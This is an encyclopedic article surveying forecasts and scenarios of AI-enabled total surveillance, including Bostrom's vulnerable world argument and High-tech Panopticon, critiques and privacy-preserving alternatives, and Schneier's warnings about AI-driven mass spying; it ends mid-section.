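# Scenarios and forecasts of total surveillance by AI

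## What total surveillance means and what kinds of prediction are made about it

Total surveillance is monitoring of nearly all people, places and communications, nearly all the time, by someone who can act on what it reveals. The secret police of the twentieth century fell well short of it, mostly because they needed people to do the watching. East Germany relied on a network of human informants. When the FBI hunted communists in the 1950s and 1960s, it tapped telephones, opened letters and kept paper index cards. Artificial intelligence (AI) may remove that limit, since software can watch camera feeds and read messages without pay or rest. Over the past fifteen years, philosophers, security scholars and people who build AI have described what might follow, and some have estimated when it could happen and how much it would cost.

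Each part of the definition rules something out. A network of number-plate cameras is mass surveillance because it records every driver who passes, suspect or not, but it doesn't record what people do at home. A census covers nearly everyone, but only once every ten years. Recordings that nobody can search give their owner little power over anyone, at least until somebody finds a way to search them. Total surveillance includes both recording what people do and listening to what they say. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, uses "surveillance" more narrowly, for a record of where a person went, whom they talked to and what they bought, and calls listening to the conversations "spying".

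The word "nearly" in the definition is imprecise. How much a monitoring system can miss and still work depends on its purpose. A traffic authority that catches half of all speeding drivers has probably done its job. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers an invention that lets a single person destroy a city, in a world where perhaps one person in a million would do it and no punishment would deter them. A state trying to prevent such attacks could miss almost nobody.

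### Four steps from a camera to a fine

Surveillance takes four steps: collection (recording data), identification (linking the data to a person), interpretation (working out what the data mean), and enforcement (acting on the result).

Traffic cameras in the Australian state of Queensland are a small but complete example of AI surveillance. The state's transport department has used AI-supported cameras since July 2021 to catch drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seatbelt, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. A camera photographs the car (collection), and the number plate leads to a registered owner (identification). Software judges whether the driver is holding a phone, and a person checks the pictures it flags (interpretation). A fine is then issued. The order can vary, and a department that cares about privacy might prefer to look up the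 owner only after a person has confirmed the offence.

Software matters so much to total surveillance because it can do checks that would not be worth hiring people to do. In an audit of the state's AI systems, the Queensland Audit Office (2025) counted 208.4 million assessments by the software in 2024. The software passed on 2.7 million of them for human review, which led to about 114,000 fines. It therefore spared people almost 99 per cent of the checking, and roughly one in 24 of the cases they did review ended in a fine. The other 23 were not all mistakes by the software, since a reviewer can drop a picture for other reasons and one car can pass many cameras.

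*AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by Schneier and Jon Penney, starts from a similar kind of camera. It describes future systems as "automated speed cameras, but on steroids" that could enforce any rule, including those against littering and jaywalking, and fine offenders on the spot instead of by post weeks later. Queensland's cameras are far more limited, since they look for only two offences, on roads, in the moment a car passes.

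A state can be nearly complete at one step of surveillance, such as recording, and weak at the next, such as understanding what it recorded. *Recording Everything* (Villasenor, 2011) cites a report that Muammar Gaddafi's security services in Libya captured 30 to 40 million minutes of telephone calls every month. Playing back 35 million minutes takes about 580,000 hours, which is a month's full-time work for some 3,600 people, not counting time to write up what they heard. Gaddafi's services could therefore record far more than they were likely to understand. Encryption produces the same gap, since a state may store every encrypted message its citizens send without being able to read any of them.

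A surveillance system can also act on a person's identity without understanding their behavior. Schneier and Penney describe Lao Duan, a Chinese man who had lost his job and defaulted on several loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras at a major intersection recognized his face, and a large electronic billboard displayed his name and citizen number with a message that he was untrustworthy. The system needed little more than his identity, because his name was already on a blacklist. Enforcement can also lag behind identification, since police who know the name of every shoplifter in a city still have to send someone to deal with them.

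Much of the recent writing concerns only one step of surveillance, interpreting the data, and the effect of improving that step depends on how much data a government can already get. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), argues that American agencies can already obtain huge amounts of data and have lacked only the staff to use it. If Patel is right, better interpretation would change a great deal in the United States, but it would change much less in a country with few cameras and poor records.

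### Bentham's panopticon, and watching that is real

Many writers on the subject use the word "panopticon", which can mislead because the original panopticon did not depend on watching everyone all the time. In *Panopticon*, a series of letters written in 1787, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a circular prison that his brother had devised. The cells form a ring around a central lodge, where an inspector sits behind blinds. Each cell has a window at the back and an open grating at the front, so the light makes the prisoner visible. The building in Bentham's example is a hundred feet across and, at four storeys, holds 192 prisoners, none of whom can tell whether the inspector is looking at him. Bentham granted that perfection would mean watching every prisoner at every instant. "This being impossible", he wanted each prisoner to believe it was happening. Because the possibility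 of being watched produces the effect, one inspector is enough for a great many prisoners. The telescreen in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* works the same way, since nobody in the novel knows when the police are watching through it.

Bentham also wanted the inspector to actually watch each prisoner for as much of the time as possible, because he thought that the prisoner's belief that he was being watched would not be enough. A prisoner would try a slight offence, then a worse one if nothing happened, and would soon learn to tell loose inspection from strict.

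In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a camera and microphone, and AI checks the feeds in real time. The name comes from Bentham's prison, but Bentham had ruled out watching everyone all the time and relied on the bluff that any inmate might be watched at any moment. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, describes Bostrom's kind of scheme better, as an army of machine watchers with unlimited time and attention. A bluff works only if people know about it and fear getting caught. Real watching can be secret, and it can in principle stop someone who has no such fear, provided that an officer or a drone arrives before the act is finished, which is what Bostrom means by preventive policing. Real watching also requires somebody or something to attend to every feed.

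Most schemes now under discussion would both watch people and make them feel watched. Schneier and Penney expect AI systems to actually watch people, but they most fear Bentham's effect on a national scale, with people censoring themselves because they assume a machine is listening.

### Five kinds of claim

Writers on total surveillance make five kinds of claim: thought experiments, scenarios, dated forecasts, cost estimates and conditional arguments. Different objections count against each kind, and much confusion comes from attacking one kind as if it were another.

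In a thought experiment, one supposes something, often something false, to see what would follow. Bostrom supposes that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal, and works out how governments would react. Even in his optimistic version, they end up with police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, as Bostrom points out, but this is no objection to the thought experiment. A critic has to show that the consequences do not follow, and might argue that people in such a world would find a milder way to survive, or that no amount of monitoring would save them.

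Scenarios describe how events could unfold, and don't need a date or a probability. Schneier and Penney set theirs in "the near future". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines that a government with "sufficiently powerful AI" could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could seize power once AI can do work that used to take many human supporters.

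These scenarios set no deadline, so the passage of time cannot refute them. If no government reads everything by 2035, a defender can still say that the near future lies a little later and that AI is not yet powerful enough. A scenario is weakened if one of its events cannot happen, or can happen only with help that the scenario leaves out, such as several thousand willing police officers. Adding events makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true as a whole, because every event has to happen.

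A dated forecast can be checked once the date has passed, provided its terms are clear. Villasenor, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in December 2011 that it would become feasible "within the next few years" for authoritarian governments to record nearly everything their people said or did. He added that governments with a history of spying on their citizens would undoubtedly do so. The first forecast could come true without the second. Anyone can check the first against public storage prices. Checking the second requires evidence about archives that secret services keep hidden, so a lack of reports proves little.

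Some forecasts give a probability, but their outcomes will be known too late to be useful. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will arise and last for a thousand years. Nobody alive today will see the outcome, so anyone who disagrees with the estimate has to argue with Caplan's reasons.

A cost estimate multiplies a few quantities to get a price. Patel calculates that having AI monitor the footage from every security camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year, and expects the price to fall steeply. A critic can dispute any of the quantities, such as the number of cameras or how often the software checks each one, or point out a missing cost, such as moving the video to the computers that process it. A correct estimate is little reason on its own to expect a government to spend the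 money, and the fact that none has done so is no evidence against the estimate.

Bostrom's central claim about surveillance is conditional. He argues that if technology lets a few individuals devastate civilization, general protection would require much stronger policing, including surveillance, along with much stronger global governance for dangers that come from states. He regards it as an open question whether technology will reach that level, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it won't. Proof that no such technology can exist would make his argument irrelevant but would not refute it. A counterexample would be a case where the technology exists and milder measures suffice. Bostrom accepts that there are some, such as when a weapon needs a rare material that governments can lock up, but he claims that milder measures do not work in general. He does not say whether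 the world should, all things considered, build such a system, and critics who take him for an advocate tend to overlook this.

Authors mix these kinds of prediction freely. Villasenor bases a forecast on a cost estimate, and Patel moves from a cost estimate to a forecast about 2030 within a few lines. It therefore makes sense to judge each claim separately, since an author can be right about prices but wrong about how governments will act.

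### Possible, affordable, deployed

The last distinction is how far along a system is. It is technically possible once someone could build it at some price, affordable once someone who wants it could pay for it, and deployed once it monitors real people.

Whether total surveillance is affordable depends on who pays for it. Bostrom estimates that keeping the whole world under constant watch would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. But there is no world treasury to pay for it, and in the poorest countries $140 is a large part of what an average person earns in a year. A cost that is small for the world as a whole, or for the United States, may therefore be more than a poor country's government can afford.

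Surveillance systems do not always cross the thresholds in order. A city can install cameras long before it can afford to store all their video. When Villasenor wrote, the Chinese city of Chongqing was installing a network of up to 500,000 cameras, but he estimated that permanently archiving their video in high resolution would cost a prohibitive $300 million a year.

Once total surveillance is affordable, whether it is deployed depends on politics, and Patel and Bostrom disagree about the politics. Patel thinks that once the technical capacity exists, the only remaining barrier is a shared expectation that the government does not do this sort of thing. Bostrom can imagine a society drifting into full surveillance because each small addition is convenient, or rushing into it after a catastrophe, but he also allows that without a clear warning the will to act may never develop. Price trends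 cannot settle this question, so the evidence has to come from what governments and voters have done.

Commentators often claim that one threshold of surveillance has been reached when their evidence shows only a lower one. The full title of *Forget the Singularity*, a 2026 commentary from the R Street Institute, says that universal AI surveillance "is here". The text describes China's camera network, mentions British mass surveillance and puts the United States "hot on its heels". But a country that is still catching up has not deployed universal surveillance, and neither has one that closely monitors its streets but hardly monitors homes.

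Even the term "deployed" covers a wide range of systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six working systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a police data platform in China. It examined how people built, bought and ran the systems as well as what the software could do. It found the same features helping authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different mixtures, where the researchers had expected the features to differ greatly. These included gaps in regulation and human checks that were ineffective because users did not follow them, which a list of each system's abilities would not have shown.

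## Bostrom's argument that a vulnerable world may need universal monitoring

Some critics of Bostrom's argument about universal monitoring take its starting claim about inventions seriously but resist its conclusion about police powers.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

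The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction, choosing a loss bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

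The semi-anarchic default condition is the world as it is now, and it has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Changing one of these features enough might avert the catastrophe, so the hypothesis does not imply that humanity is doomed.

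The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet whose inhabitants don't suspect that their urn holds a black ball. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand consists of magnesium grains with a thin, inert coating. Fire is unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers flames. But someone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to split carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire would spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they learned the chemistry, and after that almost anyone could do it. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example answers the common reassurance that anything so dangerous would already have happened by accident. Accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter,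 whereas a person who understands the chemistry can create a dangerous one deliberately.

### Who does the damage

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, and the case for universal monitoring rests mainly on Type-1, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual carry it out. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* uses the slogan "small kills all" for the same worry. The easier a weapon is to use, the less destructive it has to be to create a Type-1 vulnerability. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

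In a Type-2a vulnerability, governments or other powerful actors have a strong incentive to attack. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so that whichever side strikes first survives. In Type-2b, huge numbers of people each do slight harm for ordinary reasons such as money, and the harms add up to serious damage, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and nobody means any harm. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, physicists predicted that a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake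 was in the later calculation and not the earlier one.

Monitoring individuals does little to prevent dangers such as pollution or a first strike by a government. A state can punish polluters afterwards, and it hardly matters if a few escape. Knowing what its citizens are doing doesn't stop a government from striking first. Bostrom suspects that better control at home could make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

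### Why milder remedies fall short

Bostrom tests the alternatives to universal monitoring with "easy nukes", a thought experiment in which anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He imagines that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he also saw how to set one off with household materials. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would spread the secret further.

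Suppose next that Szilard convinces President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban publicly, so physicists who have lost their jobs wonder what is so dangerous. Some work it out, and a few tell their friends. Scientists in other countries make the discovery independently. The government cannot control the materials either. A modern society cannot give up metal, and although it could ban glass and batteries, broken panes would remain for decades and people would hide batteries.

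Deterrence fails too, but because punishment does not stop the people in the apocalyptic residual. If they are one person in a million, a world of 8 billion contains 8,000 of them, and Bostrom finds it plausible that the number is higher. Their motives include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and a wish to see what would happen. Arresting them after an explosion would be too late to save the city, so only preventive policing is left.

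To be sure of never inventing such a weapon, humanity would have to stop nearly all invention everywhere, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He does favor slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. For instance, he would discourage work on separating uranium isotopes by laser, because it makes bomb material easier to produce, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This policy gains time but does not solve the problem if protection remains much harder than destruction.

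Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual by changing people's motives would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many willing destroyers it would take to devastate civilization with some future technology, and he treats the number as roughly equally likely to fall within each tenfold step, such as one to ten or ten to 100. With a residual of 8,000 people, civilization is in danger if the number required is anywhere from one to 8,000, a range of about 3.9 tenfold steps (the base-10 logarithm of 8,000). Cutting the residual to 4,000 shortens the range to 3.6 steps, so the danger falls by about 8 per cent. Screening works better in the early years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in one kind of laboratory know how to use it.

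### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom uses the "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate fully developed preventive policing. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. Bostrom presents the tag as a slightly more advanced version of ankle tags, police body cameras and mobile phones. It continuously sends encrypted video and audio to the cloud, and AI works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

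If something looks suspicious, the software relays the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast office complexes that never close. There a "freedom officer" watches the video on several screens and listens through headphones. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a rapid response unit or a drone. A wearer who refuses to stop after repeated warnings is arrested or penalized in another way. Nobody may take the tag off except in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and motor vehicles. The authorities would not need to break encryption, since they could see what people type and what is on their screens.

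To protect some privacy, the system's software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation requires them. AI and human supervisors monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

In one of two variations that Bostrom describes in the endnotes, the software sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who have a duty to watch it and vote. The authorities receive the full feed only if at least ten of the citizens think the clip deserves investigation. This would take some power away from the officers, but every alarm would take up the time of 100 people and show them a stranger's private life.

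The other variation limits the tags to a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". That would spare nearly everyone but give up much of the protection, because anybody could use an easy nuke and the list would include only people whom someone already suspects.

Bostrom says that whether the full system would stop an attack depends on how long the weapon takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they differ from lawful activities. He thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could plausibly deal with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities. Easy nukes may not be among them. Someone who places a piece of metal between two sheets of glass could be building a bomb or mounting a butterfly, and if the assembly takes two minutes, no drone will arrive in time. With billions of wearers, even a small false alarm rate would also produce more alarms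 than the officers could handle.

If monitoring stopped 99 per cent of the estimated 8,000 would-be destroyers, 80 would still get through. Measured in tenfold steps, as before, the danger would fall by only about half. This helps explain why Bostrom asks for "virtually perfect reliability" against a germ that could kill billions, a standard that no police force has come near.

### Drifting into it, or rushing

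The Panopticon could come about politically through gradual drift or a sudden rush. Gradual drift doesn't require anyone to decide to build it. Surveillance grows because companies collect data to sell advertising and set individual prices, the public demands action against child abuse and small-scale terrorism, and authoritarian governments want to suppress their opponents. Eventually one more step completes the system. The sudden rush would be a crash program. Bostrom thinks a disaster could trigger it, as could seeing clearly that one was coming.

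Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also imagines preemptively imprisoning anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. The two policies are nearly the same, since 99 out of 100 people with a 1 per cent chance would never try. A milder version would only bar suspects from obtaining the materials needed for an attack.

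A crash program may come too late. Bostrom thinks the system would take many years to build, whereas a popular blogger could explain how to turn the findings of a biology paper published a week earlier into a weapon. A rush can work against easy nukes, because losing one city leaves time to protect the others, but not against a germ that kills billions on its first release.

So Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later switch it fully on. Technical and legal safeguards could reduce the risk. Under what he calls structured transparency, several independent parties would have to approve the system's use, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision. He adds that a careful project in calm times might even lower the risk of tyranny, if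 it took the place of a reckless one during a crisis. That is possible, but a half-built system could just as easily help someone finish a reckless one faster.

### What the paper claims, and how readers took it

Bostrom argues that universal monitoring and strong global governance would protect against a wide range of vulnerabilities, and that this is a considerable reason to favor them. Someone who thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis half as likely as Bostrom does should give this reason about half as much weight. The argument supports only the power to suppress very reliably what a very large majority strongly condemns, which excludes uses such as catching jaywalkers or dissidents.

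Bostrom gives no overall verdict on universal monitoring. The dangers he lists include that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, and that majorities could impose their views on people who once found refuge in anonymity. People who believed that everything they said was on the record might become guarded and bland. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, that government might never let anyone try an alternative. His practical advice is modest and includes tracking key biotechnology equipment, checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA, rather than selling synthesis machines to anyone.

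Many readers nevertheless concluded, understandably, that he had proposed the Panopticon. The list of policy implications on the first page states that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". This applies only if civilization is to have a general capacity to deal with black balls that put mass destruction in everyone's hands, but that condition is easy to forget. Bostrom then says almost nothing about the drawbacks until near the end, because he thinks people already know them. He describes the Panopticon in detail, including its office buildings, job titles and cost, and thinks that at that cost it would plausibly save money through ordinary crime reduction alone. Only an endnote explains that he chose the name "freedom tag" for its Orwellian sound, to remind readers of the ways someone could use such a system.

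One of Bostrom's defenders, the astronomer Milan Ćirković, complains in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that other scholars have misunderstood Bostrom. As Ćirković reads the paper, the measures grow more oppressive only in proportion to the threat. Still, readers were right to see a push towards surveillance. Bostrom says explicitly that anyone who had overlooked this reason should now view policies that strengthen policing and global governance in these ways more favorably.

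### How many people would do it

The most natural objection to Bostrom's argument may be that very few people want mass destruction. Most terrorists want things such as territory or the release of prisoners, so a government can sometimes bargain with them, and they would gain nothing from a ruined world. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer, and they also need knowledge, equipment and patience. Means of killing thousands have existed for a long time, and hardly anyone has used them.

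An easy weapon would weaken much of this reassurance, because its user would need little skill. Both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. But his figure of one in a million is a guess, and the right figure matters more for some weapons than for others. At one in a billion, the world would contain eight such people. If each destroyed a city, the deaths would fall well short of 15 per cent of humanity, but eight people with a germ that could kill billions would be more than enough to pass that threshold.

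Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism creates a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy everything. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually moves towards tyranny and so produces more such people.

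A novel is weak evidence for this, and Ćirković calls for research. The effect would matter most if monitoring worked badly. If a system doubled the number of attackers and stopped only half of them, as many would succeed as before, but if it stopped nearly all of them, far fewer would succeed.

### Whether defenses could keep pace

Protective inventions may arrive in time. Cheap vaccines and better air filters could blunt an engineered disease, and people could live further apart if bombs threatened cities. Some enthusiasts for progress go further and argue that if every dangerous invention has a protective counterpart waiting to be discovered, faster research shortens the time that humanity spends exposed.

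Bostrom's definitions already account for part of this objection. A technology counts as a vulnerability only if it devastates civilization by default, and the vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. If vaccines always prevailed, the hypothesis would therefore be false. The remaining disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders usually win such races. An attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place, whereas defenders have to manufacture and distribute their protection nearly everywhere, which can take years after its invention. Faster research would not shorten that delay. On the other hand, far more people and money would be devoted to defense.

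Nielsen calls the optimistic view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that civilization is extremely unlikely to develop capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He sees the friendly and vulnerable worlds as two ends of a range, and says he implicitly believed in the friendly one for most of his life but has begun to doubt it. He complains that many technologists take the hypothesis for granted and refuse to argue for it. He thinks people's opinions depend heavily on their training, since physicists and chemists, unlike economists, have often seen simple rules produce violent surprises. If he is right, confident opinions on either side deserve some suspicion.

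### Whether the remedy is worse

The monitoring system might cause a worse catastrophe than those it prevents. States have committed many of the worst mass killings in history within their own borders, and a system capable of stopping any bomber would also let a government suppress any opposition. Its operators would have to stay in power to keep it running, which gives them a reason to crush dissent. They might also hold back inventions that enrich possible rivals, while developing dangerous weapons for their own use. If 15 per cent of humanity resisted and the government killed them, the devastation would be on the scale that the system was meant to prevent.

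Bostrom considers something close to this in an endnote, where rulers have an AI police force that can suppress any resistance and robots that can replace workers. He counts a massacre by such rulers as another civilizational vulnerability. But he suggests that they would often have little incentive to commit one, because they could keep their power without killing anyone and could easily afford to give everybody a good life. A ruler with other motives might still kill people, and a dictatorship with such tools might last a very long time.

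Nielsen is wary of the Panopticon, but he wonders why modern surveillance has not done more damage. Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about a typical citizen, yet it and other large collectors of data seem to have harmed surprisingly few people. He does not offer them as a model. Their record is also limited evidence of how a world authority would behave, because Apple has competitors, is subject to courts and governments, and has customers who can leave.

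Bostrom's argument points towards some kind of world authority that could compel states to comply. If one country refused to monitor its people, anyone who wanted to release a deadly germ could go there to do it, and the germ would spread to every other country. Bostrom therefore writes that it would be "unacceptable" for a single state to opt out of monitoring or some equally reliable safeguard, even if its constitution guarantees privacy. He notes that in theory one dominant superpower would do as well as an international institution.

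That creates a single point of failure, a phrase Bostrom uses himself. It is also doubtful that such an authority would use its power well. Governments already have the power to stop subsidizing wasteful farming and fossil fuels, and many keep paying because the recipients are well organized. People who trusted the monitoring would also probably spend less on vaccines and emergency stocks, so an attack it missed would do more harm. Layering several imperfect defenses would avoid this. Bostrom does not object to layers, but he expects some threats to get through all the layers other than monitoring.

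### Watching less, or watching differently

Several writers accept much of the danger but look for a response that intrudes less on ordinary life. Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, starts from a premise close to Bostrom's, that technology may reach a point where one person's share of humanity's resources is enough to destroy the world easily, and that society would need to change significantly to cope. He proposes monitoring things instead of people. In biology, this might mean a DNA synthesizer that reports what it makes, whoever is using it, while people who never use one are not monitored.

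Tracking materials and equipment works well when a weapon requires something rare, as real nuclear bombs do. It fails for easy nukes, because inspectors would have to track materials as common as window glass. Much therefore depends on whether future weapons require rare or common materials, and this may change with prices. The Foresight Institute warns that DNA manufacture could soon become cheap enough for people to print deadly proteins or cells at home. Tracking the equipment would then require a monitor in the house, though it would record only the machine's activity and not the family's.

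Even where the state has to search people, it may not have to learn much about them. In a talk on the future of surveillance, Ben Garfinkel (2018) gave the example of a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Opening the bag reveals everything else in it, whereas a perfectly accurate sniffer dog reveals only what the officer needs to know, and the owner can hear whether it barked. Software might do the same by screening data so that no person sees most of it. That would also remove some of the temptation to look people up for personal reasons. "LoveInt" was the word staff at the US National Security Agency had for looking up their partners and former partners, which they did often enough to need a name for it.

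Cryptography can go further by letting agencies search records without collecting them. Garfinkel describes a robber who has robbed three banks. Police traditionally obtain tens of thousands of people's records from the mobile phone towers near the banks and look for a number that appears in all three sets. A method from 2014 finds the matching numbers while the other records stay encrypted, so the police learn only one or two names. A similar technique compares companies' accounts for signs of tax fraud and shows the tax office only the discrepancies. An agency could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show the public that it was following an approved procedure, without revealing details that might help criminals evade it.

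These methods weaken the supposed trade-off between privacy and security, but they work best when the searcher knows what to look for, as the police do in the bank example. Nobody can train a dog to find a type of bomb that nobody has imagined. The dog also has to sniff every bag, and its owner could retrain it to find leaflets, so the most valuable part of the scheme is the proof that the search followed an approved procedure.

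Nielsen hopes for something more ambitious, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible. He has no design yet, but he is encouraged that there are obvious improvements to try, since most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and no effective competition.

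Ćirković would prefer that researchers map possible technologies and how they depend on one another before anyone develops them, so that people can avoid the dangerous ones, Bostrom's "black balls". A mechanic finds faults in a similar way, by knowing how a car's parts fit together, but mechanics learn from cars that already exist. A good map of unbuilt weapons would also help anyone who wanted to build them, and Bostrom warns that even risk assessment can spread dangerous knowledge. Ćirković also proposes opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalizing their followers and victims. This carries less risk and is worthwhile for many other reasons, but by Bostrom's reckoning it would reduce the danger only slightly.

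David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that cameras would spread whatever anyone did, and that citizens should be able to watch the people watching them. In the High-tech Panopticon, this would mean that anyone could watch the freedom officers at work. That would make abuse harder to hide, but it would not make bombers any easier to catch. If everyone's feeds were open too, people would have to worry about their neighbors and employers as well as the police. In a 2008 reply, which Nielsen cites alongside the book, Schneier objected that the same information is more useful to the stronger party, since a citizen who learns a police officer's name still cannot arrest the officer.

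## Warnings that AI will read and interpret everything already collected

Most of the warnings published since 2023 describe surveillance that would need hardly any new equipment, because it would start from what states and companies already hold: location records, card payments, emails, video and recorded calls. Nobody has ever employed enough analysts to go through more than a little of this material. The people issuing the warnings claim that AI can now do the analysts' work, at a price that keeps falling. A government could do this quietly and begin with data it collected years ago, whereas Bostrom's Panopticon would need billions of new cameras, one worn around nearly every neck.

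### Surveillance and spying

Bruce Schneier's warning in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) rests on his distinction between surveillance (where people went, whom they talked to and what they bought) and spying (what they said). Surveillance used to be slow and expensive. Phones, payment cards and apps made it cheap, since a computer can sort places, times and sums of money without understanding them.

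Conversations still needed a human listener, and Schneier said in an interview, Malwarebytes' *In conversation* (2024), that "there weren't enough humans to listen to everything". Software could search for keywords, as Chinese censors did, but he calls that coarse and easy to get around.

He expects AI that can summarize speech to let investigators search saved conversations as they can already search saved location data. Cheap storage lets them keep everyone's location data and search it later, with no suspect in mind. They can find every pair of phones that moved towards each other, were turned off, and came back on an hour later moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting. With saved conversations, they could ask whether anyone told a man to do what he did, or who is planning to attend a protest. To map an organization, they could look for someone who gives similar instructions to several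 people, and then see whom those people pass them on to.

Schneier wrote in 2023 that the world was "about to enter the era of mass spying", and he repeated the phrase in a 2026 law journal version. He gave no date, but the tools are already on sale. One of his footnotes mentions a car company that feeds passengers' conversations into Google's Gemini, which sorts them by content and raises alerts about risky situations. That company already had the recordings, whereas a government that wanted to do the same for a whole country would first have to obtain the conversations.

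### From a phone call to an answer

In a hypothetical case, a woman phones her brother and talks for nine minutes, mostly about their mother. She also asks him to come to the main square on Saturday with two friends and a banner. The telephone company's equipment sends a copy of the call to a state agency. Speech recognition software transcribes the call, marking who spoke and when. A language model then summarizes the transcript in two lines, saying that the caller asked her brother to join a protest and that he was unsure because of work.

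The next step needs little AI. A database matches the two telephone numbers to names, to the phones' past locations, and to the bank card the woman used to buy cloth and paint on Monday. Thousands of other calls go through the same steps. On Thursday an official asks the software who is organizing Saturday's protest. It searches the summaries and finds eleven people who gave others similar instructions, seven of whom had spoken to the woman first. It puts her name at the top of a list, with links to the calls.

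Nobody has listened to the recordings yet, and the answer could be wrong for several reasons. The transcript may contain a wrong name. The brother's joke about burning down the town hall may appear in the summary as a threat. The phone may belong to the mother. Even if every step is correct, seven organizers may have called the woman because she owns a van. The official can still play back the recordings, but whether he does will probably depend on how much a mistake would hurt him.

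Schneier concedes that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but notes that people do too, and that AI is improving quickly and can run as millions of copies. His answer is fair for a single call but weaker for a whole country, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, while a thousand human listeners would make different ones.

### Instant fines and slower social change

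Schneier and Jon Penney, a law professor at York University in Canada, took the argument further in The Guardian in July 2026. They expect systems that would fine people on the spot for trivial offences, add each offence to the offender's government record, and alert the authorities and perhaps the public.

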